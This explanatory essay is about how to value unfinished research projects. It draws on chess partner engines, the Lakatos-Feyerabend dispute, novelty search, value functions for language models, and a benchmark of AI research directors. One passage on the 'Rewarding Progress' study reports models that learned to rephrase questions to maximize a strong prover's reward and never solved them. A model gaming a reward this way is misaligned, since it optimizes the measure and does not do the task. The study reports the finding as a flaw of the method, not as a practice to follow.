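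| Strong partner | Tag team, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 0% |

All three engines beat Leela's team, although Leela easily beats each of them in ordinary chess. Weakness alone doesn't explain this, since a team of two Maias did very badly. By Leela's own evaluation, Expector's moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But Expector's Maia lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's Maia, which more than made up for Expector's slightly worse moves.

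Much of this advantage came from setting traps for the opposing Maia, and a research group handing over a project has no opponent to trap. A version of Expector that tried only to trap the opponent scored 62.5%, and one that tried only to help its own partner scored 57.0%. The second version is the fairer comparison for handovers, and it still beat Leela's team.

The researchers also tried a variant called hand and brain, in which the strong engine names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move with it. The new engines scored between 55% and 60%, but only Expector improved its partner's moves. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said he does something similar when he plays this variant with weaker players, often picking a worse move that suits his partner better.

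The clearest rank reversal appeared when the weak partner changed. Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish, a chess engine of a different design, until it played about as well as Maia, and built a second Expector for it. They then tested both Expectors with both partners:

| Expector built for | Playing with Maia | Playing with weakened Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 66.5% | 44.0% |
| Weakened Stockfish | 43.5% | 55.0% |

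The two weak partners were equally skilled, so the reversal must come from their different styles of play. A value function that took only the next player's skill as input would not have captured it.

These results concern very unequal partners. Strong players may agree about most positions, as AlphaGo's success in predicting human experts' games suggests. Chess results also can't show how often reversals happen in research. That would require evidence from research projects that someone new has taken over.

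If reversals are common, training a value function becomes harder in practice, because a single laboratory finishes too few projects to supply the labels and would have to use other laboratories' records. Hamade and colleagues tested something close to this with 23 models of individual human players, giving Expector only a general model of players with a similar rating. Expector scored above 50% by a statistically significant margin with 18 of them, but its median score was 53.3%, compared with 66.5% when it had an exact model of its partner. Records from other laboratories may therefore be good enough if those laboratories work in a similar way, but misleading if they are equally good and work differently.

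## The view that a project cannot be valued before its results are in

Records of past projects help to value a new project only if it resembles some of them. Sceptics argue that the most important projects often resemble nothing that came before. They point to ideas that looked hopeless for decades before they succeeded, and to discoveries that came from work with a different aim.

This scepticism combines two claims. The first is that an unfinished project doesn't have a value yet, because nobody can list the ways it might end or because the standard for judging it doesn't exist yet. If so, a value function has nothing to learn. The second is that the project already has a value, but nobody can know it until the results are in. If that is right, the question is how accurately the available evidence lets us estimate it.

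*Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* (Virmajoki, 2023) discusses an argument by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre that seems to support the claim that no value exists before the results are in. Nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because anyone who could state the prediction would already have invented the concept. The argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but it leaves open whether people can estimate the chance of one. AlphaGo's value network estimated the chance of winning without describing the moves that would win. In Virmajoki's example of fusion power, nobody can predict whether it will be commercially useful, but physicists can judge whether an experiment is good enough to help answer that question. Similarly, the return G only needs a rule for scoring results once they arrive. One such rule is to count the people who use a result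 within 20 years, which works even for results that nobody can yet describe.

### When to give up on a research programme

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging whole research programmes, which he thought fairer than judging one theory at a time. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members agree to keep, a surrounding belt of hypotheses that they may change, and a plan for which problems to tackle. It is progressing as long as it keeps predicting new facts with some success, and degenerating if it only explains facts after they turn up by chance or a rival predicts them. For example, the followers of Copernicus predicted the phases of Venus, while the followers of Tycho Brahe, who had a rival theory of the planets, explained them only afterwards. When a progressing programme explains more than its rival, scientists can shelve the rival.

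The test rates a programme on its record so far. Lakatos didn't demand progress at every step. He thought a programme far behind its rival might still make a comeback, and he wrote that one can be "wise" only after the event.

In 1970 Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected, in *Consolations for the Specialist*, that a test for degenerating research programmes never gives anyone a reason to stop. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, so the test can guide decisions only if it has a time limit. But Lakatos had argued against rejecting new theories at once because they need time to develop, and a supporter can say the same after ten or twenty bad years. Whatever the limit, the supporter can ask why not wait a little longer. In *For and Against Method*, Motterlini reconstructs the dispute as a dialogue drawn from the two men's letters and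 papers. In it, Feyerabend compares a failing programme to a caterpillar just before the butterfly emerges.

Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists. He held that people may rationally stick with a degenerating programme, provided they admit its poor record. But he also wanted journals to refuse their papers and research foundations to refuse them money. A foundation that follows this rule has to decide when a record is bad enough to refuse funding, so it needs the time limit that Lakatos declined to give.

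Neither Feyerabend nor Lakatos needed to deny that research programmes have values. Feyerabend objected that nobody can know when a programme's bad run is final. Lakatos thought that people could learn something about a programme's future from its good record, but only with an extra assumption, which he called an inductive principle, linking his scores to progress towards the truth. In Motterlini's dialogue, Lakatos uses this principle to suggest that scientists should put most, but not all, of their resources into the programme that has been progressing.

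A time limit doesn't have to be arbitrary, however. It can come from the same kind of calculation as the point at which to give up on training the monkey. Suppose a programme has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound programme has a 10% chance each year of a breakthrough worth 30, an unsound one never has a breakthrough, and each year's work costs 1. Another year is worth paying for as long as the programme's chance of being sound is above one third, because 1/3 × 0.1 × 30 = 1. After seven fruitless years the chance is below one third, and the reason not to wait a little longer is that the eighth year would cost more than it could be expected to bring in. Different starting figures give different limits:

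| Initial chance that the programme is sound | Worth of a breakthrough | Fruitless years before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 7 |
| 80% | 30 | 20 |
| 50% | 300 | 32 |

Feyerabend's objection still applies to these inputs. A supporter and a critic could agree on the whole record and the method of calculation but still set limits 13 or 25 years apart. The programme's results so far may not show whose starting figures were better.

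A scientific community also doesn't need everyone to stop at once. Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend’s well-ordered science*, describes how the philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point with continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, carried on anyway, and Kitcher thought this better than having everyone give up. In his model, a community divides N units of resources between two theories so as to maximize the chance of reaching the truth:

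p₁(n) + p₂(N − n) − (the chance that both theories are true)

Here p₁(n) is one theory's chance of success if it gets n units of resources, and p₂(N − n) is the other's chance if it gets the rest. If extra resources add less and less to a theory's chances, the best division can leave some people working on the less likely theory. But the model works only if someone knows p₁ and p₂, and Kitcher didn't explain how anyone could find them.

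### Shaw's challenge

Shaw calls the missing step the projection postulate, the assumption that people can predict the content of future research reasonably well. Every grant application relies on it. Yet someone in 1910 who wanted to fund research relevant to today's understanding of the greenhouse effect would have had no reason to choose work on blackbody radiation. Climate science now depends on that work, which studied the radiation given off by an ideal absorber of light.

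Shaw's main argument, drawn from Feyerabend, concerns how far ahead people look when they compare two ideas. Suppose a funder prefers idea A to idea B because A should yield more within ten years. B might yield far more in a hundred years, but no one can put a probability on something that far ahead. The ten-year comparison therefore justifies funding A only if the results are needed within ten years. Shaw accepts such urgent cases but thinks they justify only part of a research budget. He adds that no one ever exhausts an idea. Ptolemy called the motion of the Earth ridiculous, and astronomers revived the idea many centuries later.

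Shaw writes that the value of an idea, or at least the value we are aware of, can be determined only after people have pursued it. This is compatible with both sceptical claims, but his argument relies only on the claim about knowledge. He says that choosing idea A would be a mistake if idea B turned out to be worth more from a "God's eye view", which assumes there is a fact about what each idea will be worth.

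That standard seems too demanding, because it judges a choice by the return that eventually arrived, not by the average return. Someone who declines a lottery ticket at a bad price hasn't made a mistake just because the ticket later wins. If nobody knows anything about either idea's distant future, this ignorance favours neither, and it is reasonable to choose by the ten-year difference. Shaw's argument is stronger when one idea belongs to a mature field with small, steady gains and the other is new. Most of the new idea's value may then lie in the distant future, and a ten-year score would leave that value out.

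Shaw went further in 2022 and challenged even minimal criteria for what deserves pursuit. As Virmajoki explains, philosophers have proposed criteria such as explanatory power, conceptual clarity and the ability to handle outstanding problems. People apply these criteria using what they already accept, but a successful project may overturn some of it. Galileo's research conflicted with much of what was accepted in his time, so a requirement to fit that knowledge would have ruled it out. The right background for judging a project would be the knowledge that exists after it has succeeded. This argument comes closest to the claim that no value exists before the results are in, because the standard for judging the project is one of those results.

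Virmajoki replies that the argument assumes radical change in science, and that nobody knows how often such change will happen. By his account, Shaw accepts that people can predict some aspects of science in some contexts. The challenge is therefore an objection to criteria meant to apply everywhere, but it does not rule out local ones.

A value function depends heavily on the source of its labels. A network trained on past referees' opinions would learn the standards that Galileo's work violated. One trained on the eventual outcomes of projects could learn that some proposals did well despite conflicting with accepted theory. But people would still have to score those outcomes by present standards, so a future revolution could make some of the labels wrong.

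### Working on an idea without believing it

Ideas like continental drift are less puzzling if people distinguish accepting a theory from pursuing it, which means working on it to see where it leads. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction in 1977. According to *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* (Lichtenstein, 2021), Laudan would judge acceptance by how well a research tradition solves problems now, and pursuit by how fast it is improving. Suppose one tradition has solved 100 problems, two of them in the past decade, and a newer one has solved ten, eight of them in the past decade. A scientist could reasonably accept the older tradition's theories while working in the newer one.

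This explains how du Toit could have been right to work on continental drift even if the evidence at the time was against it. It doesn't completely answer the sceptics, because a rate of progress is still a record of the past, and a project that began last month has no rate to measure.

Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, argues instead that a hypothesis deserves pursuit if scientists can expect to learn enough from it to justify the cost. Plausibility is only one factor. Suppose one hypothesis has a 5% chance of being confirmed, would be worth 100 if it were, and costs 1 to test. Another has a 60% chance, would be worth 10, and costs 4. The less likely hypothesis has the higher expected net gain, 4 compared with 2. Nyrup develops this idea in a family of decision-theoretic models, where the value of pursuing a hypothesis is much like V^π with knowledge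 as the payoff. As with V^π, someone has to supply the probabilities.

A project can sometimes be valued before its results are in, even if the probabilities are known only roughly. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, point to the search for the Higgs boson, a predicted particle that physicists found in 2012. From the 1980s on, physicists expected the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider to teach them a great deal whether they found the particle or ruled it out. If finding it was worth 10 and ruling it out was worth 8, the search was worth between 8 and 10 before costs, whatever the chance of finding it.

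Few projects offer this kind of guarantee. For the rest, Duerr and Fischer propose a "virtue-economic" account. An idea's benefits are the good qualities its theory can reasonably be expected to have, such as fitting the data, explaining a lot and cohering with other knowledge. Competent scientists weigh these prospects against the costs, in a way that has to agree with their judgements about other, usually well-understood, cases. The outcome is usually a reasoned comparison, not a calculated number. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, add that some candidates may be impossible to rank when each is better by a different criterion.

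The virtue-economic account answers the demand for certainty well. Scientists can have sound reasons to call an idea promising even if it later fails, just as a doctor can have sound reasons for a treatment that doesn't work. But on this account, scientists should check their weighing against familiar cases, which gives them little guidance about an idea unlike any of those cases.

### Steps that do not resemble the goal

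The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that great discoveries usually depend on steps of this unfamiliar kind, which they call stepping stones. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they give the example of jazz and blues, which led to rock and roll although nobody in the early twentieth century could have predicted it or was trying to bring it about. If the stepping stones don't resemble the final achievement, anyone who scores unfinished work by its closeness to the goal will throw them away. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls an objective deceptive if it points a search in the wrong direction.

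Their best-known evidence comes from simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steers each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly selects some of the networks and makes randomly altered copies of them. In objective-based search, it selects the networks whose robots get closest to the exit. In novelty search, it ignores the exit and selects the networks whose robots do something new, such as ending up in a part of the maze that few others have reached. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the most similar behaviours seen so far:

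novelty(x) = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours)

In its own maze experiments, *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) set k at 15. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, found that novelty search did significantly better than objective-based search, both in mazes and in making a simulated two-legged robot walk. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison in harder mazes and added surprise search, which rewards behaviour that departs from what recent trends would predict. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 100:

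| What the search rewards | Very hard maze | Extremely hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | 85 | 48 |
| Surprise | 99 | 67 |

Random selection also failed in every run of the extremely hard maze, so ignoring the exit isn't enough. A successful search also has to keep track of what it has already tried.

These results are strong evidence against using closeness to a goal as a measure of progress, but closeness is only a proxy for value and can differ greatly from it. Suppose one robot stops 2 metres from the exit, but a wall is in the way and the route around it is 30 metres long. Another stops 10 metres from the exit and has 12 metres to travel. If reaching the exit earns 50 points and each metre travelled loses 1, the first robot's position is worth 20 points and the second's is worth 38, even though the first robot is closer to the exit.

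Evolution works on the steering networks, though, so a network's value to the search is its chance of having a descendant that solves the maze. This is a value under a policy, with the evolutionary algorithm as the policy. A researcher could estimate it by restarting evolution from the same network 100 times and counting the successes. An unfinished search in these mazes therefore has a value that people can estimate. The objective-based searches failed because they scored networks on something other than this chance.

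*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* stresses that the maze stands for problems in which nobody knows the steps in advance, so it is not enough to reply that a map would solve it. A fairer test would be to train a value function on many solved mazes and then try it on a new one. It might learn that dead ends near the exit are traps, which would help if the new maze had similar traps. The comparisons between novelty and closeness do not test this.

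### Picbreeder, with human and artificial judges

Picbreeder is a website where visitors breed pictures. A small neural network draws each picture, the visitor selects the pictures she likes, and the software makes altered copies of their networks for the next round. Other visitors can continue from any published picture.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, traced the ancestors of a picture of a skull. The skull took 74 generations to evolve, and its ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. They then ran the same software with six Picbreeder pictures as targets, replacing human choice with automatic selection for resemblance to the target. The software failed to recreate the more complex pictures, and it recreated the simpler ones only with much larger networks than necessary.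 In workshop slides, Stanley called the typical best results after 30,000 generations "terrible". He argued that a better measure of resemblance would make matters worse, since the skull's ancestors didn't look like a skull.

The contrast between 74 generations and 30,000 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the automatic search had to reach one particular picture, while the visitors could end up anywhere. Woolley and Stanley picked out the skull afterwards from a large collection, and if the site started again, its visitors would probably never breed that skull. Woolley and Stanley also report that people who set out to breed a particular kind of picture, such as a butterfly, usually fail. The experiment shows that selecting pictures for their resemblance to a target works badly, even when the software is known to be capable of producing the target, but it doesn't show that anyone could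 tell which early pictures had the best prospects.

Still, the visitors were judging unfinished work without a target. They selected pictures that interested them, and newcomers often found an appealing one within 10 to 30 generations. This kind of judgement is closer to a learned value function than to a fixed objective.

Earle, Arulkumaran, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, gave the visitors' job to Gemini 2.5, a Google model trained on images and text. They measured how widely the resulting pictures, and captions describing them, spread over the range of possible images and meanings. Higher scores mean more variety:

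| Who selects | Variety of pictures | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini, default settings | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| 1,000 Gemini agents | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human visitors | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With its default settings, the model produced hardly more variety than random choice, but a population of 1,000 agents came close to the variety the human visitors produced. When the model had a longer memory, variety fell to 0.512, well below random choice. In one such run, its highest-rated pictures all became lids of drinks cans, each with a perfect score. The 1,000 agents kept returning to fine-grained patterns in which a person would have trouble recognizing anything.

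So a trained model acting as judge can keep a search varied without a target, but it can also get stuck on things it rates too highly. Variety is only indirect evidence about value, because Earle and colleagues didn't test whether the model could predict which pictures would be useful starting points for later ones. The model also bred a car and a skull, but its training data presumably included many of both, whereas a scientist looking for a new kind of theory has no examples of it to learn from.

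### Which stepping stones a value function could recognize

A project can have a value even if nobody can describe what it will discover, so the claim that no value exists can be defended only where the research would change the rule for scoring its results. The claim that nobody can know the value is also too broad, as the Higgs search shows, but it can still be defended for ideas that have no useful precedent.

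Suppose the records of past projects include many instruments that did little for the problem they were built for but later opened up another field. A value function trained on these records could rate a new instrument highly even if it brought its builders no closer to their goal. A score based on closeness to the goal would overlook that instrument. The new instrument wouldn't have to look like the old ones, only share the features that had predicted their later use, such as measuring something that nobody could measure before.

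If an idea shares no such features with earlier successes, the function can only estimate its value from how unfamiliar ideas have done in general. Suppose one in 1,000 has led to a discovery worth 5,000 and the rest have led to nothing. Each new unfamiliar idea then has an estimated value of 5. This estimate may be accurate, and a funder can conclude from it that such ideas are worth trying if they cost less than 5 each. But they all get the same score, so the funder can't use it to choose between them. Shaw discusses distributing research money by lottery, which would be just as good a way to choose here.

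Even the average is hard to learn when it depends on such rare successes. An archive of 1,000 unfamiliar ideas would have a 37% chance of containing no successes, in which case a value function trained on it would value every such idea at zero.

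## How much the outcome depends on who continues the work

Records of past projects show how they went for the people who did them, but someone else may do a similar new project. To measure how much that matters, a researcher would have to give copies of one half-finished project to several teams. Nobody can copy a laboratory project like this, but a half-finished solution to a mathematical problem is only text, so a researcher can give it to several language models and count how often each reaches the right answer.

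*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines the success probability of a partial solution as the chance that a particular model will reach a correct answer if it continues from there. This is V^π(s) with a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A value function trained on one model's results may therefore be wrong about another's. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits its error into two parts:

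estimate − q₂ = (estimate − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Suppose a project has a 65% chance of success if the model that supplied the labels continues it, but only a 30% chance with the model that will actually continue it. An estimate of 70% is then 40 points too high. Only 5 of those points are ordinary prediction error, and the other 35 come from the difference between the two models. More labels from the first model could remove the 5 points but not the 35.

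### One value function for every model

Some researchers think the second part of the error is small enough to ignore. One common way of training a language model on human preferences also trains a value function, which has to be updated as the model improves. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, propose training a single value function in advance, freezing it and using it to guide any model. They argue that the reward for an answer is the same whichever model wrote it, because it depends only on whether the answer is correct or whether people like it.

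The method raised the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from 20.6 to 39.2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 36.3 for the usual method. It also needed 30–40% less memory. In a separate test of how well each value function judged answers, the frozen value function scored 68.1, while the one trained alongside its model scored 60.6.

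But the argument applies only to finished answers. The result of a finished game of Go doesn't depend on who played the moves either, yet the chance of winning from the middle of the game depends on who plays the rest. The value function that Huang and colleagues trained also depends partly on the model, since one of its inputs is a sample of the model's other answers. They acknowledge that a frozen function may give poor guidance if the model changes a lot during training. Their results show that one value function can be good enough to train several models, but not that a partial answer has the same value for all of them.

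A partial solution does not always reveal how capable its writer is. If it did, the model could be left out, because V(s) would contain everything that V^π(s) does. Zhang and colleagues, who designed V0, give an example. The problem asks for the smallest possible value of |z − 1 − i|, rounded to a whole number, where z is a complex number and z − 4/z is purely imaginary. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion both began by writing z as x + yi, and both correctly found that z must lie either on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2 around the origin.

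The remaining step is to find the shortest distance from these lines to the point (1, 1). The larger model used the fact that the point is inside the circle, √2 from the centre, to get a shortest distance of 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The smaller model switched to a trigonometric formula and made mistakes. Zhang and colleagues put the value of the shared opening at roughly 1 for the larger model and roughly 0 for the smaller one.

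This example refutes the claim that the text of a partial solution always determines its value, but it is only one example. It shows a level shift, meaning that the same opening has a different value for each model. A rank reversal would require a second opening that was worth more than this one to the smaller model but less to the larger.

### Learning from a solver's record

V0 avoids this problem because its input includes the solver's record, here its answers to 256 earlier questions, each marked right or wrong. When the solver improves, V0 can use a newer record without being retrained.

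Zhang and colleagues tested V0 on three models at many points in their training. They measured each model's true success rate on a question by letting it try ten times. The table compares V0 with an ordinary value function that learned alongside each model, and gives the range over the three models:

| Test | V0 | Ordinary value function |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking questions for one model, early in training | 0.88–0.89 | 0.64–0.73 |
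| Ranking questions that were absent from training | 0.69–0.71 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Telling which of two versions of a model does better on such a question | 80–90% | 30–51% |
| Average squared error on such questions | 0.14–0.17 | 0.27–0.58 |

The ranking score is the chance that the function scores a question the model usually gets right above one it usually gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. A much larger model, given only the question and no information about who would answer it, scored between 0.54 and 0.66 early in training, so the solver's record helps a good deal. But on new questions, V0's predictions were still typically off by about 40 percentage points. Always predicting 50% gives a squared error of at most 0.25. V0 did better than that, and the ordinary value function did worse.

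Training a function on many solvers also creates a tempting shortcut. Let Y be success or failure, X the question and C the solver's record. The information that X and C together give about Y splits into two parts:

I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C)

I(Y; C) is the information the record gives about the outcome without the question, and I(Y; X | C) is the information the question adds. Suppose half the data come from a solver that gets 80% of questions right and half from one that gets 20% right. Someone who knows neither the solver nor the question has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether each answer is right. Knowing the solver reduces this to 0.72 bits. A value function can therefore cut its error substantially by ignoring the questions and predicting 80% for one solver and 20% for the other. Its predictions would be well calibrated on average but useless for choosing between two questions.

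Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by also training V0 to score a question that a solver answered correctly above one that the same solver got wrong. Adding a constant to all of a strong solver's scores doesn't help, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A value function for research would need similar training, or it might learn little more than which laboratories usually succeed.

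The length of the record matters too:

| Earlier questions in the record | Ranking questions for one model | Telling which version does better |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 128 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 256 | 0.71 | 84% |
| 512 | 0.73 | 86% |

With 32 questions, V0 usually identified the stronger version of a model but could hardly predict which questions suited it. So a short record is enough to estimate a level shift, but recognizing a rank reversal takes a much longer one, and few research groups have finished 256 projects. A follow-up, *V0.5* (2026), combines V0's prediction with the results of a few fresh attempts, which take little work for a mathematics question but a lot for a research project.

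Rank reversals do occur among these models. Zhang and colleagues report the success rates of 11 models on 12 sets of questions. All 11 did best on simple arithmetic problems and worst on the two sets from AIME, an American mathematics competition, so the models agree about the extremes. In between, they often disagree, even when their average scores are almost the same:

| Model | Hard competition problems | Minerva Math | Average of all 12 sets |
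|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 44.8% | 28.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3 Thinking, 30 billion parameters | 28.5% | 51.4% | 42.7% |

The larger model solved fewer than 1% of the 2024 AIME problems, while a related 4-billion-parameter model solved 29%. A length limit may have cut off the larger model's answers, since "thinking" models write at length before they answer. If so, the gap reflects how each model works within a limit rather than a difference in mathematical knowledge. It would still matter to anyone deciding which questions to give the larger model.

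V0 assigns a value only to the starting prompt, before the model has written anything. Its results therefore show how much the outcome depends on who does a whole task. Zhang and colleagues leave valuing partial solutions to future work.

### Handing over a partial solution

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) handed unfinished work from stronger models to weaker ones. The three stronger models wrote out their reasoning on a set of problems, and the researchers cut each piece of reasoning into ten parts. They then gave four weaker models the first part, the first two parts and so on. In some runs the weaker model had to answer at once, and in others it could continue the reasoning first.

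Without any help, the four models already ranked two kinds of problem differently:

| Model | AIME problems | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6% | 61.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.0% | 10.2% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 36.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15.6% | 8.1% |

Before any work had been done, Qwen3-1.7B was better at the logic puzzles and the other three models were better at AIME, so the ranking was reversed. Once the weaker models had all of a stronger model's reasoning, they came on average within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger model's own accuracy on AIME and within 3.6 points on the logic puzzles. By that stage the reasoning usually contained the answer, so there was almost nothing left to do.

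On a set of knowledge-heavy multiple-choice questions, the models that had to answer at once showed a level shift, in which their scores differed at the start, stayed in much the same order as they received more of the reasoning, and converged near the end. On AIME, models that had to answer at once did about equally well at every stage, and in 94.5% of cases a model's first correct answer came only after the answer had appeared in the reasoning it received. When models could continue the reasoning, 88% of first correct answers came before the answer appeared. Cheng and colleagues looked at 494 cases in which a partial solution let a model solve an AIME problem that it couldn't solve alone. The partial solution supplied a useful approach in nearly half of these cases and an intermediate result in nearly half.

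The effect of changing who continues the work therefore depends on how much work remains. A new laboratory may get much the same result as its predecessor would have if the project is nearly complete, but may not if the project is still an idea. The comparison with research is limited because these problems have known answers and the stronger model always wrote the partial solution.

The outcome may also depend on how compatible the two models are. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), handovers in the middle of a solution often worked when both models came from the same family, such as Google's Gemma models, but some handovers between families were unreliable. If this holds generally, a half-finished solution could be worth more when a weaker model from the same family continues it than when a stronger model from another family does. Which of two half-finished solutions from different families is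 worth more could then depend on which model continues them. Taking over may also require skills that a model rarely uses when it works alone. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tests 15 models on two such skills: recovering from misleading steps they didn't write and making use of helpful ones.

### Scoring a step by another model's chances

So far, a difference between two models has been a source of error. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use one deliberately. They wanted to reward a model for each good step in a solution as well as for the final answer. Their measure of progress is

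progress = (chance of success after the step) − (chance of success before it)

where the chances belong to a second model that would finish the solution, which they call the prover. Using the learner's own chances would add nothing, because ordinary training already takes them into account.

A very weak prover fails wherever it starts, so every step appears to make no progress. A very strong prover succeeds even after a useless step, such as restating the question, so its success rate doesn't distinguish that step from a good one. When Setlur and colleagues trained models to maximize a strong prover's chance of success, the models learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

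One way to make a prover stronger is to give it K attempts and count the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, then at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose that step A raises q from 10% to 30% in one solution, and step B raises it from 50% to 80% in another:

| Attempts | Chance before and after step A | Progress from A | Chance before and after step B | Progress from B |
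|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 30% | 20 points | 50%, 80% | 30 points |
| 4 | 34%, 76% | 42 points | 94%, 99.8% | 6 points |
| 32 | 97%, 100% | 3 points | 100%, 100% | 0 points |

The four positions have the same order in every row, so extra attempts change their values but not their ranking. However, step B makes more progress for a prover with one attempt, while step A makes more for a prover with four. Two research groups could likewise agree on which of two projects is worth more but disagree on which would gain more from its next experiment.

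The experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A prover made from four attempts by the 2-billion model worked better than one made from two or 32. When the researchers used the scores to guide a search for solutions, the 27-billion model did better with the 9-billion model as its prover than as its own prover. In training, the 2-billion model was the best prover for both itself and the 9-billion model. Rewarding progress in this way made training about six times as efficient as rewarding only the final answer, and raised accuracy by more than 7%.

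Setlur and colleagues also prove that a good prover must separate the learner's good steps from its bad ones and must not rank them too differently from the learner. The second condition is needed because rewarding a step that helps the prover but hurts the learner trains the learner in the wrong direction.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried the method on a puzzle their learner could never solve. Ten paths of ten points each lead out from a centre, and the learner has to find the path that ends at a given point. They used provers based on two models that solved about 65% and 85% of these puzzles. The provers gave a non-zero score to about 50% and 60% of steps, so they were neither too weak nor too strong to provide a signal. The learner still never solved the puzzle and often ended up repeating the same characters or words.

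Prakash and Buvanesh believe the provers were too poorly matched to the learner, though they didn't test this directly. They had also written their own version of the method because no official code was available. The result fits an extreme level shift. The learner's chance of success was close to zero from every position, so it had no ranking of positions to reverse, and it got no closer to a solution when a step brought the prover closer. Adding easier puzzles, with five paths of five points, eventually let the learner solve the hard ones.

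### Different directors for the same research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to directing a research project than solving a puzzle does. It has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. In each run, a person or an AI system acts as the director, who designs experiments and interprets the results. A second AI agent writes all the code and runs the experiments, much as MIRA hands its investigations to another agent. The second agent is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether the director is a person. Each run allows up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Because the coding agent and time limit are the same in every run of a task, differences in the results come from the director and from chance.

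The human directors were 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and models were compared with the best attempt. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier on that task was 2.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was probably a more efficient director than the best expert, though how much more is uncertain. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, about one eighty-fifth of Opus 5.5's, with everything except the director held constant.

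The average may hide rank reversals. Jaffe and Sherburn report that a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to reach a target on task A and 10 hours on task B, and a model's multipliers are 10 on A and 0.5 on B:

| Director | Hours for A | Hours for B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 20 | 10 |
| Model | 2 | 20 |

The model's average multiplier is about 2.2 (the geometric mean of 10 and 0.5), close to that of Opus 5.5. If both targets are worth the same, the expert should start with B and the model with A. We can't tell from the published averages whether the best order reverses like this for any real pair of tasks, but differences of this size make it likely.

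The directors also worked differently. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. So a project with noisy results may be worth relatively more to an expert, and one that needs many quick variations to the model.

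In a further test on four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Both fell by slightly more than half, and the models' order did not change, although with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models would compare with experts under the same conditions.

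None of these directors took over another's half-finished work. The closest evidence is that 21% of runs directed by GPT-5 still improved after 30 of their 40 hours, compared with 43% of runs directed by Fable 5.1. But each model was continuing its own project, so the runs differed in the state of the research at that point as well as in how the director continued it. TasteVal also assigns every director its problem, so it doesn't measure differences in how well directors choose what to work on.

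### Projects that changed hands

Human projects usually change hands for reasons that affect more than who does the work. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died while still active, and compared each one's field with similar fields whose leading researcher had lived.

After a researcher died, their former collaborators published much less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the researcher published about 8% more, and an unusually large share of their additional papers became highly cited. They also drew on different earlier work. The field became less attractive to the collaborators and more attractive to the newcomers, as one would expect from a rank reversal.

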